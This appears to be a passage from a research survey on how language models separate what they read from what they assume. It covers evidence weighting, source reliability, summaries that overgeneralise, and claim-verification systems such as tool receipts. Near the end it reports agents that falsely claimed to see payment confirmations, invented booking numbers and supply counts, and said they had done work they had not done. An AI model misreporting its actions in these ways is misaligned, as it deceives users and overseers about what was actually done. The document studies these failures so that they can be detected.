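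Suppressing a model's recall of facts about particular people and places would not stop it from making assumptions. With its names replaced, the Prado note would read roughly "Facility1 closes at 20:00. Person1 arrived at 21:00 and went home." A reader who has never heard of the Prado or Dana would still assume that the visitor left because the place was closed. The models without names even did better on tests of common sense, which require this kind of everyday knowledge.

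### No probe yet for assumed claims

The AttriWiki probes can classify an answer only as read or remembered, so they have no category for an answer the model inferred. Brink and colleagues begin their paper with an airline chatbot that told a customer about a 90-day period for claiming a bereavement fare, though no such rule existed. The example is based on a case that Air Canada lost. The chatbot may have inferred the rule from how airlines usually treat such requests, but the probes would still have to classify its claim as read or remembered.

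No published study appears to have trained a probe to distinguish claims a model was told from claims it assumed. The closest work, *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), used probes to identify whether people who showed a model something they had made wanted appreciation or criticism. Some messages stated this ("Be blunt"), while others only implied it, for example by calling the object a birthday present for the sender's mother or saying that it would go in a portfolio. On the messages that only implied it, probes were right 87% to 95% of the time across six models, compared with 65% for a classifier that used only the words. Some of this accuracy may reflect the warmth of the messages, since probes trained on warm messages were right on only 63% to 83% of neutral ones in a separate test.

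The models did not always use this information in their replies. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe could perfectly identify messages that stated a wish for appreciation, but 35% of the model's replies to those messages offered feedback. When Kwon strengthened a closely related direction in the model's internal activity, that share fell to 2%. Three of the six models had a clear gap between what a probe could identify and how they replied.

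Kwon also found that a probe trained only on stated wishes worked perfectly on a set of messages that left the wish unstated, such as one from someone who was six months sober and wanted to tell somebody. The models must therefore represent stated and inferred wishes in similar ways. We would expect this if the models didn't encode whether a wish was stated, but they could still encode that separately, in a direction this probe ignores. Kwon did not look for such a direction.

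A probe for assumed claims would need to control for wording. Told claims usually share their wording with the context, while assumed claims often don't, so a probe could succeed just by detecting repeated words, as the AttriWiki classifiers seem partly to have done. Researchers could reduce this risk by rephrasing the told claims and building the assumed claims from words in the document.

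## Whether models weigh and word a claim according to its source

Even if a probe could identify the source of every claim from a model's internal activity, the model would still have to use that information. It should rely more on well-supported claims, and its wording should show the reader which claims those are.

Suppose two doctors each estimate that a treatment works 80% of the time, one after 10 patients and the other after 64. Their beliefs have the same *content*, the estimate, but different *weight*, the number of observations behind it. Each doctor then treats 16 new patients, of whom 4 recover. If they pool their old and new cases, their estimates become:

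- after 10 earlier patients: (8 + 4) / (10 + 16) = 12/26 ≈ 46%
- after 64 earlier patients: (51.2 + 4) / (64 + 16) = 55.2/80 = 69%

(Eighty per cent of 64 is 51.2, which isn't a whole number of patients, but using it keeps the starting estimates equal.) The doctors would have given the same estimate beforehand, so the difference between them appears only when new evidence arrives. A doctor who writes down "works 80% of the time" without the number of patients has not kept the information she needs to revise the figure correctly.

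### What 64 observations are worth

*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the weight of language models' beliefs about a coin with an unknown bias. Each model received evidence in one of four forms: a list of tosses, a count of heads and tails, a source's statement of the probability of heads, or an instruction to assume some probability. It then saw 16 new tosses, 25% or 75% of them heads, and estimated the probability again. The study tested nine open-weight models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters.

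To calculate the weight, the researchers fitted the formula

new estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

where π is the share of heads in the old evidence and κ the share in the new tosses. The weight is w = 16a/S. For someone who pools the tosses correctly, w equals the number of old tosses. For example, if raising the old share by 10 points raises the new estimate by 8 points, and raising the new share by 10 points raises it by 2, then w = 16 × 0.8/0.2 = 64. Because w is a ratio, a model that keeps all its estimates too close to 50% can still get the right weight.

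The table shows the weights for six of the models when the question was how likely heads was on the next toss.

| Model | Summary of 8 tosses | Summary of 64 | List of 8 tosses | List of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 8 | 64 | 8 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19 | 7 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 11 | 6 | 32 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 32 | 0 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4 | 16 | 0 | 22 |
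| Qwen3.8-27B | 8 | 108 | 1 | 28 |

The three smallest models gave a summary about the same weight whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. They used the proportion of heads but made little use of the total. The larger models responded to the total, but Qwen3.8-27B gave it too much weight, treating 64 summarised tosses as 108. Many of these figures are imprecise (the 95% interval for Qwen3-32B's figure of 32 is 19 to 51), but the pattern is still visible.

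Li and colleagues also compared lists and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same estimate. After the same 16 new tosses, four of the six models moved the estimate based on the summary 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. Qwen3.8-27B moved the estimate based on the list 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary, and Qwen3-32B moved both equally. The three largest models came no closer to the correct weights than the smallest ones did.

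The wording of the question also mattered. When a source simply stated a probability, Qwen3-8B gave the statement as much weight as 288 tosses if asked how many heads to expect in the next 100, but only as much as 10 tosses if asked how likely heads was on the next toss. The correct answer to the first question is 100 times the correct answer to the second.

These results come from models that answered without reasoning in writing. Li and colleagues suggest that such a model makes a fresh estimate from the text each time rather than keeping a count of its evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 tosses from the part of the model's processing that came after the list. This reduced the list's influence on the current estimate to 34% of its original size and the weight to 29%. The model had still processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so if it had been carrying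 a running total forward, hiding the early tosses should have mattered much less.

When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts, added the new ones and calculated an answer. They then gave 64 tosses a weight of between 58 and 67, whether the tosses appeared as a summary or a list. Among proprietary systems, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also gave weights near 64 for both forms, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

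This matters in practice because many assistants compress long conversations into notes. A note that a supplier "usually delivers late" may be based on two deliveries or fifty, and a model that reads it later can't tell which. Including the number of deliveries solves part of the problem, but only if the model uses that number in its calculations.

### Acting on a source's track record

A statement's weight should also depend on who made it. In the coin experiment, the models learned that the source's earlier reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. A good reasoner would discount the less reliable source from the start and abandon its figure once the tosses contradicted it. Only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 tosses, the reliable source's figure kept 83% of its influence on the model, while the unreliable source's figure kept 45%. Llama 3.1 8B did neither when asked for the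 expected number of heads.

*What Counts as Evidence?* studies track records in 500 invented scenarios. In one type, two sources disagree, for instance about where something is. One has been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the better source are

(7/8 × 1/2) : (1/8 × 1/2) = 7 : 1

so a model that always picks the likelier answer would switch whenever the researchers swapped the two track records. The Qwen models that recognised the better source without acting on it are at one extreme of a wide range. The last column of the table shows how much a model's choices changed when reports came from separate observations instead of a shared one.

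| Model | Identified the better source | Choices changed by swapping track records (points) | Choices changed by independence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 0 | 0 |

All six models could identify the better source. GPT-6 Sol always acted on this distinction, while GPT-5.4 almost never did, even though it responded strongly to whether the reports were independent. So a model can use one kind of information about sources well and neglect another.

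Prompts can increase the effect of a source's track record. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, restating the relevant facts after the scenario raised the effect of swapping track records from 1 to 26 points in one and from 5 to 14 in the other. Arranging the same facts as a structured record made little further difference. Adding a rule about how to weigh evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, it stayed below 1 point throughout.

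These scenarios give the source's track record in the context, but a model usually has to recall how reliable a real newspaper or website is. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site had given some figure, and asked again. They used 132 sites of known reliability, and the figures ranged from one third of the true value to three times the true value.

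How far a model moved its answer was almost uncorrelated with the site's reliability (0.03) and only slightly more correlated with its popularity (0.07). Answers to different questions vary enormously in size, which could hide an effect in these correlations, but even within the same question, the more reliable site produced the larger change only 51% or 52% of the time. Models kept their original answer in nearly half of all trials, often because it was right, which left less room for the source to matter. Larger and newer models were better at resisting claims that would take them further from the truth, but no better at taking the site's reliability into account. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the finding may not hold for current systems.

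This may be partly because the models had only a rough idea of which sites were reliable. When they had to rate a site before answering again, their ratings correlated at 0.41 with the independent ones. Rating the site first raised the correlation between its measured reliability and the size of the change, but only to 0.09. The size of the change correlated much more strongly with the model's own ratings, at 0.46. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models both misjudge sources and fail to apply the judgements they make. The 0.46 may overstate how well the models apply their judgements, because they had already seen the site's figure when they rated the site. A model that found the figure plausible could have rated the site more highly for that reason.

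### Repetition and independent evidence

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they learned the fact separately. Suppose each source is right 80% of the time about a question with two equally likely answers. One report gives odds of 4 to 1 that its answer is correct. A second, independent report that agrees raises the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If the second source is only repeating the first, the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

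*What Counts as Evidence?* separates these cases. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second messenger relay the same observation changed them by 6. When the second messenger instead brought a separate observation, the choices changed by 59 points more. This pattern is close to how a good reasoner would respond. The difference between shared and separate observations was 75 points for GPT-5.4 and 42 points for GPT-6 Sol, although independence had almost no effect on GPT-6 Sol in the scenarios behind the table. The effect of independence on a model's choices evidently depends on what else the model has to weigh.

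The scenarios state where each report came from, which real documents often don't. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) describes other work from 2026 in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, until the less credible source's claim appeared several times. This matters for models that keep notes. If a model guesses that Dana left because the Prado was shut, and the guess then appears in its notes, a summary and an email, a later reader may find three documents that agree, though all three rest on the same guess.

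### The user, the document and the model's training

What a user says, what a document says and what a model learned in training sometimes conflict. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested this with 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Before each multiple-choice question, the prompt could include a claim about the answer, made by the user, a document or both, and each claim could be right or wrong. The researchers kept the wording of user and document claims comparable, so that they differed mainly in their source.

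In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, a correct claim from a document raised the odds of a right answer more than one from the user did. On average, the increase from a user's claim was about 0.9 times the increase from a document's, but this ratio ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. As a group, the Llama models were influenced more by users before post-training and more by documents after it.

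Whether this preference is sensible depends on the question. A museum's web page is a better source for its opening hours than a visitor is, but Dana is a better source for where she is now than a calendar is. The experiment used questions about common sense and arithmetic, for which neither the user nor the document was inherently the better source.

The more serious problem was that most models accepted wrong claims too readily. When a model had been wrong, it adopted a correct suggestion 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. But when it had been right and the user or document contradicted it, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Most of the models had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, which probably made the problem worse. Training on examples with different combinations of right and wrong sources helped models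 tell correct suggestions from wrong ones.

### What changes when "someone said" it

People signal how well they know something by how they phrase it. Jhang measured whether models respond to this phrasing, using 240 short situations and statements about them. In an example adapted from the paper, the ground is wet and people are holding umbrellas, and the statement is that it has rained. A new sentence then mentions a nearby festival where people splash each other with water, which makes the statement less likely. In other cases, the new sentence makes the statement more likely. The prompt introduces the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

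In all 15 set-ups tested, the models' probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average when the new sentence was presented as something "you learned". In 13 of them, the probabilities moved 2 to 9 points less when "someone said" it, a reduction of about a tenth to a third or slightly more, depending on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities moved 25.3 points for learned information and 5.4 points less for hearsay, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's moved 22.0 points and 3.1 points less. The other two models, gpt-oss-120b and a small Qwen model, showed no clear reduction.

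Nobody knows how large the discount should be. The data record only whether each sentence makes the statement more or less likely, and a stranger's remark about a festival may be good evidence. The size of the discount therefore doesn't show whether models trust hearsay too much or too little.

Although the models discount hearsay, it also made the probability move in the wrong direction more often in all seven set-ups for which Jhang reports this measure. The share rose from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 9.2% to 11.7% in GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang takes this as evidence that presenting a fact as hearsay can change the direction of the response as well as its size. Random variation could explain some of the increase, because it reverses small movements more easily than large ones. Two answers to the same prompt differed by an average of 2.3 points in GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 in Qwen3-8B.

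Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, compared many more ways of phrasing a claim. They wrote about 66,000 false statements in 19 styles, such as "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". They checked whether models that knew the right answer gave the false one. The analysis covered 16 models with up to 30 billion parameters.

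Appeals to authority persuaded models more than the average style did, while reports of somebody's belief and statements with "might" persuaded them less. We would expect this from a model that takes sources and confidence into account. "I've heard that" did not differ reliably from average. But models also gave in more often to commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), formal language, emotional appeals and the tone people use with small children, none of which is evidence that a claim is true.

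"Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked among the most effective styles, but a model that then answers as if London were the capital may be doing what the user asked rather than being persuaded. Every statement was false, so Du and colleagues could not test whether models accept true claims more readily from better sources.

### Languages that mark the source in their grammar

English speakers can add "apparently" or "I saw" to show how they know something, but they don't have to. Many languages mark the source of information in their grammar, which linguists call *evidentiality*. Depending on the language, a verb ending or particle may show that the speaker saw an event, inferred it or heard about it.

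Turkish has two past-tense endings that differ in this way. Linguists write them as *-DI* and *-mIş*, with capitals for sounds that change to match the rest of the word. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali, and usually suggests that the speaker witnessed it. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means the same, but suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone. Linguists disagree about whether *-DI* itself expresses direct knowledge or is an ordinary past tense that often suggests it.

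Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, tested whether the choice of ending also depends on how much the speaker trusts a source. Seventy-five native speakers completed sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". About 29% of the answers used neither ending. Among the rest, 67.7% used the direct form when the source was trustworthy and 51.8% when it was not.

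By the traditional rule, people should have used *-mIş* almost every time, since they had not witnessed any of these events. But they used the direct form more than half the time even for the neighbour's news. The choice of ending therefore reflects how committed a speaker is to a claim as well as how she learned it. Someone who guessed from the ending alone whether the source was trustworthy would be right only 58% of the time, since (67.7 + 48.2)/2 ≈ 58.

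The researchers then gave ten models a larger set of 200 sentences in three ways: with an open gap, with an instruction to use the past tense, and with a choice between the two forms. The table gives the share of direct forms for trustworthy sources minus the share for untrustworthy ones. For people, who saw only the open gap, the difference was 15.9 percentage points.

| Model | Open gap | Past tense requested | Choice of two forms |
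|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +9.6 | +13.4 | +12.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Turkish | +6.9 | +2.2 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Orbita | −14.0 | +18.1 | +7.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, tuned for Turkish astrology | −20.4 | −9.7 | +10.9 |

Most models were unstable, and some used the direct form more often for the less trustworthy sources. The paper reports Orbita's reversal in the first column as statistically significant, but its test treated three runs of each sentence as separate data. The settings made those runs nearly identical, so the test overstates the evidence. Many answers also used neither ending. In the open version, only 11% of the astrology model's answers were usable, and one model produced no usable answers.

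Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models differ clearly. That holds for the models as a group, but Gemma 3 27B shifted in the expected direction in all three versions. When models had to choose between the two forms, their accuracy was mostly 50% to 58%, which Karakaş and Şimşek call close to chance. People would also have scored about 58% by the same standard, so low accuracy does not distinguish the better models from people. However, the human effect was consistent, while no model's effect in this version remained statistically significant after correction for testing ten models. None of the ten was a leading system, and the smallest had only 10 million parameters.

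The experiment also does not test whether models separate what they were told from what they assumed, because every sentence reported what somebody else had said. Only the trustworthiness of that person or institution varied. Turkish would suit such a test poorly anyway, because *-mIş* covers both hearsay and inference. Under the traditional rule, a model summarising the Prado note should use *-mIş* both for Dana's arrival, which it was told, and for her reason for leaving, which it assumed. A language with separate markers for reports and inferences would suit the test better.

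Karakaş and Şimşek did not test whether regularly choosing these endings helps people keep track of how they know things. Their experiment recorded which endings people chose, not how well they remembered where their knowledge came from. The endings might help, since Turkish requires speakers to mark how they know something and children have to attend to the difference to speak correctly. But a speaker who misremembers an inference as something she saw will sincerely choose the ending for things she saw, so the grammar may not prevent such mistakes.

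## Inferences reported as facts, and systems that label claims by source

People who ask a model to write a summary or book a flight seldom ask where each statement in the reply came from. If the model has mixed what it assumed with what it was told, the only sign is in its wording. There are published error rates for summaries and for answers with citations. For agents (models that act through tools), most of the evidence is individual cases, which show that the error happens but not how often.

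### Summaries that go beyond the source

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned results about a specific group or quantity into general statements, the past tense into the present, or findings into recommendations. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug effective and safe for such patients, though the trial's stated conclusion didn't mention safety. The broader claim may well be true, but the summary presented an assumption as the trial's result.

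The table shows how often a summary of a medical abstract made a general claim when the abstract made none. Of the 100 abstracts, 20 contained a general claim, so the highest possible score was 80%.

| Model | Simple request | Told to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 57% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 58% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 51% | 67% |
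| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 26% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o worse, and across all the models tested it nearly doubled the odds of a general conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. The warning in the mock trial didn't help people either. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, worked better. The odds of a general conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at the more usual 0.7.

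The overgeneralisation rates include some very mild changes. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the results by type for the four older models. In every condition, the number of overgeneralised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so the tense change may be the only problem with some of them. Saying that coffee "does not increase" extra heartbeats goes only slightly further than saying it "did not increase" them, and many people write summaries in the present tense out of habit.

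Experts had summarised 100 of the medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and their summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a general conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, and habit doesn't explain that difference. However, these experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have generalised more.

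*Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models may write this way because they overestimate the credibility of general claims. When DeepSeek-V3.1 rated such claims, it often justified its ratings by citing related findings or a scientific consensus. If models do the same when they summarise, they are recalling some of the broader claims from the wider field, rather than assuming them, and presenting them as the result of one paper.

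### Research reports by newer systems

All of those models are now old. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested newer systems on a related task, writing research reports from many documents. The paper calls a claim *smoothed* if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. For example, one report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than another. It cited a paper in which people preferred the first method's images, but a table in the same paper gave that method a lower score on another test.

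To find such claims, one model searches the cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge model then receives all this evidence, sorted by topic, and scores the conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5. The table gives results for the largest of four sets of questions, with about 65 reports per system.

| System | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Severely smoothed (4 or more) |
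|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

On every set of questions, at least 22% of each system's conclusions were materially smoothed. The systems ranked differently on summaries, where Claude models stayed closest to the originals, so a model that summarizes one abstract faithfully won't necessarily do as well with thirty documents.

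Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more, but within each system the number of documents made almost no difference. This suggests that the method does little to penalise long reading lists, even though a search for contrary evidence is more likely to succeed among more documents. Reading the sources may matter more. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and presumably knew the rest from search results. Singha Roy and colleagues think that limited reading contributes to smoothing, although Luna smoothed less than most of the other systems.

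### Real quotations that do not establish the answer

When a model supports a claim with a quotation, the user can check that the words are in the source. In *Reading Is Not Leaking*, Al Ameen (2026) asked four models 128 questions about each of 16 invented companies. The models could read each company's whole public record, including filings, job advertisements and interviews. They had to support their answers with exact quotations and answer "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient. Al Ameen also had a key with the truth about each company, much of which the record did not reveal.

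The first column of figures shows how many of a model's cited answers had only word-for-word quotations. The second shows how many of those answers matched the key, leaving out unclear cases. The last two cover only correct answers with word-for-word quotations. They come from a separate audit, in which a judge without the key decided whether the quoted record established the answer.

| Model | Quotations exact | Answer correct | Quotation established the answer | Same, with added articles |
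|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 73% | 65% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92% | 49% | 30% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79% | 50% | 27% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 56% | 3% | 48% |

Even when Mistral's answer was correct and its quotation genuine, the quotation usually didn't establish the answer. One model answered that a company was not preparing to raise money and cited a sentence about the previous year's accounts. Companies rarely announce that they aren't raising money, so "no" is a sensible guess, but the record doesn't state it. The quotation makes the guess look like something the model read. This is an inference-as-fact error, but an accuracy test would mark the answer correct.

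Al Ameen describes the problem with accuracy scores in a formula:

accuracy = L × RA + G

L is the share of questions that the record answers, RA is the share of those that the model gets right, and G is the share of all questions that the model gets right without support from the record. Suppose the record answers 30 of 100 questions and two models each get 24 of those right. The first answers "undetermined" to the other 70 and scores 24%. The second guesses on those 70 and gets 40 right, so it scores 64%, although it reads the record no better. In the actual test, always giving the most common answer without reading the record would have got 479 of 1,842 answers right. The best of the four models got 212, largely because the models often answered "undetermined".

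The last column shows the results after Al Ameen added 64 articles that plainly stated many of the missing facts. The quotations then established far more of the correct answers. Models evidently can cite the right passage when there is one, and have the most trouble when there isn't. The rates therefore depend heavily on how many unanswerable questions a test contains. The companies were also synthetic, and Al Ameen was comparing the models with his own system.

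### Agents that report what they did not see

An agent can act on its own mistake. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from joint tests by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes. An agent booking flights through a web browser clicked "Pay", and the tool returned a message saying to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details. It then created two calendar events marked as confirmed and told the user that the booking was complete.

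Clicking "Pay" usually leads to a payment, so the agent's first claim was a plausible assumption, but it was wrong to write "I can see". The calendar events also included a reservation number, which nobody could infer from a click, so the number was closer to invention. In a few other runs, agents guessed an employee's email address from the company's name and sent mail to it without checking the staff database.

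Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *AGENTABSTAIN*, which tests whether agents recognise tasks they shouldn't carry out. In one task, an agent had to check the available disaster-relief supplies before submitting a request, but the researchers had removed the tool for checking. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools and reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 medical kits and a submission number, all made up. In another task, the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application was missing. The same model used a tool that returned different information, then wrote that "upon reviewing the application details" it had found no payment schedule. This is closer to an inference-as-fact error, because the model drew a conclusion from one source and attributed it to another.

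People picked out all of these cases because they were striking. Baek and colleagues read a 10% sample of the runs and then searched other runs for the same behaviour, without counting how often it occurred. Liu and colleagues report rates, but for a different failing. Across 17 models, agents correctly handled about 60% of the tasks they should have declined. In about 20%, they went ahead without objecting, and in 2.6% they went ahead and then claimed to have held back. Some of the agents that went ahead will have presented a guess as a fact, but others simply followed an instruction they should have questioned.

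Their results do help explain why agents go wrong. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received that output and continued anyway, much like the models that could name the better of two sources but didn't act on it.

Liu and colleagues also tried a strict instruction never to guess missing details or present unverified results as complete. It made two models better at identifying which tasks to decline. Their d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 in Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.32 to 1.80 in DeepSeek V4 Pro. In Claude Opus 4.7, d′ hardly changed (1.73 and 1.77), but the model declined 41% of the tasks it should have done, up from 19%. The researchers wrote the instruction knowing which problems the test contained, so an ordinary warning would probably help less.

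### Checking claims against receipts

If instructions are unreliable, software around the model could check its claims. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system of this kind called NabaOS. It sorts claims using categories from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that began to classify the sources of knowledge around the second century CE. Basu adapts them as follows:

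- *pratyakṣa*, perception: the claim repeats the output of a tool
- *anumāna*, inference: the model concluded it from the output of a tool
- *upamāna*, comparison: the claim rests on an analogy
- *śabda*, testimony: an outside source, such as a website, states it
- *abhāva*, absence: a search found nothing

A sixth category, "ungrounded", covers claims without evidence, including anything the model recalls from training. Perception and testimony correspond roughly to told claims. Inference covers both deduced and assumed claims, which the system doesn't separate.

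Suppose a user asks an assistant to check for messages from Alice. The model requests an email search, but the surrounding software runs it and writes a receipt. The receipt records the tool's name, the time, the number of results, basic facts such as senders and subject lines, and hashes of the search terms and the output. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that didn't happen.

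The model then receives the emails and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim with its category and the receipt it relies on. The software checks each tag differently. Here the search returned three emails from Alice, one with the subject "Deadline update".

| Claim | Model's tag | What the software checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sent three emails | Tool output | The receipt is genuine and records three results | Verified |
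| Alice sent five emails | Tool output | The receipt records three results | Rejected |
| Alice seems worried about the deadline | Inference | The emails it relies on exist | Shown as an inference |
| Alice says she is worried about the deadline | Tool output | The claim resembles the facts on the receipt | Uncertain |
| Bob hasn't written | Absence | A search for Bob returned nothing | Rejected, since nobody searched for Bob |

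The third and fourth rows show what NabaOS adds. It can keep the claim that Alice is worried, which may be a good inference, and label it as an inference. A checker that could only accept or reject claims would have to either pass it without a label or remove it. But NabaOS checks only that an inference's premises exist, so "Alice is about to resign" would also pass if the model tagged it as an inference from her emails.

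### How well the receipts work

Basu tested the system on NyayaVerifyBench, a set of 1,800 agent responses in four languages. 600 were clean, and the other 1,200 each contained a planted error, with 200 errors of each of six types. To plant an inference presented as fact, Basu worded a conclusion, such as Alice's worry, as if the tool had returned it. NabaOS detected 82.3% of these inferences, while the best of the other methods, a classifier trained on features of the response, caught 72%. The paper's abstract leaves out the 82.3% figure. NabaOS did better on invented tool calls (94.2%) and on false claims that a search had found nothing (91.3%).

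The published figures aren't entirely consistent. Each of the six types of error was equally common, so the overall detection rate should be the average of the six rates, about 87%, but the paper gives 91%. An exact share of 200 errors would also be a multiple of 0.5%, which 82.3% isn't. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the 82.3%, but not the gap between 87% and 91%. It seems safer to read 82.3% as "roughly four in five".

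Because Basu planted the errors, the benchmark measures how well the detector works but can't show how often models make such errors. That frequency affects what share of the detector's warnings are false. NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of clean responses. If 5 in 100 responses contain an inference presented as fact, it would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about four others, so about half its warnings would be false. If 40 in 100 contain one, it would catch about 33 and wrongly flag about two.

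Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, because when a researcher rewrites a sentence, the model itself hasn't made a mistake about where the claim came from. If a model mistakes its own conclusion for something it read, it may repeat that mistake in the tag.

### Auditing beliefs before acting

*Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents SAVER, a method that has a model check its reasoning before it acts. SAVER prompts the model to reason about a question in four different styles, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence, and selects two chains of reasoning that differ in structure. An audit checks each step for six kinds of fault, including missing assumptions and unjustified inferences. For each fault, the audit specifies what would count as a correction, and the model rewrites only the faulty steps. This repeats until the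 audit finds no more faults, up to ten times.

In one example, the model had to answer how many people an arena could seat. It estimated 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged the number as unsupported, and the model replaced it with the exact figure from a document.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

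| Method | Faults per chain | Chains without faults | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1.98 | 25% | 38.3% |
| Debate between several copies | 1.33 | 37% | 43.1% |
| SAVER | 0.37 | 81% | 43.7% |
| SAVER without the audit | 1.37 | 43% | 43.8% |
| SAVER without the repairs | 1.56 | 34% | 44.0% |

The audit and repairs removed most of the faults but did not produce more correct answers. Perhaps many of the unsupported steps were good guesses, in which case removing them still makes the reasoning more trustworthy. The audit may also have flagged harmless steps. The results don't show which explanation is right, because Yuan and colleagues counted the faults with the same auditing procedure that SAVER uses to remove them. SAVER edits its reasoning until it passes that audit, so a low fault count is expected. The models were small, and the tests consisted of questions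 and factual claims, so they don't show how much the method would improve an agent's actions.

### Whether a model can check its own sources

Both systems rely on the model to label the sources of its own claims. If it can't tell what it read from what it assumed, its tags will be wrong in the same places as its answers. Basu acknowledges that detecting inferences presented as fact depends partly on honest tags, and warns that a dishonest model could label everything as tool output. But an honest model could also mislabel its claims, just as people can sincerely remember an implication as a statement. Models also leave tags out. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 85% for open-weight models, and NabaOS treats all claims in an untagged response as ungrounded.

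The receipts avoid this weakness because the software writes them as the tools run, so they are accurate even when the model's account is wrong. They would expose the disaster-relief report immediately, because it was written without any tool calls and so would have no receipts. Comparing claims with a log already works in practice. In one of the tests by Baek and colleagues, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the staff handbook. An automated judge checked the call that sent the email, found no attachment, and marked the task as failed.

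But a receipt shows only that the model received a text, so someone still has to check whether the text states a particular claim. If a model reads the Prado note and writes that Dana left because the museum was shut, the receipt will show that the model received the note, but not that the note gives no reason for Dana's leaving.

Even a strict record of sources can omit an assumption, as Al Ameen's own system shows. The system uses no language model and computes each answer from stored passages, so the answer does come from the passage it cites. When asked how many people one company employed, it found a sentence about salary letters going to around 400 of the team and answered 400. The correct number was 450. The answer relied on the assumption that the letters went to everyone, and the system's certificate recorded the source correctly but not the assumption.

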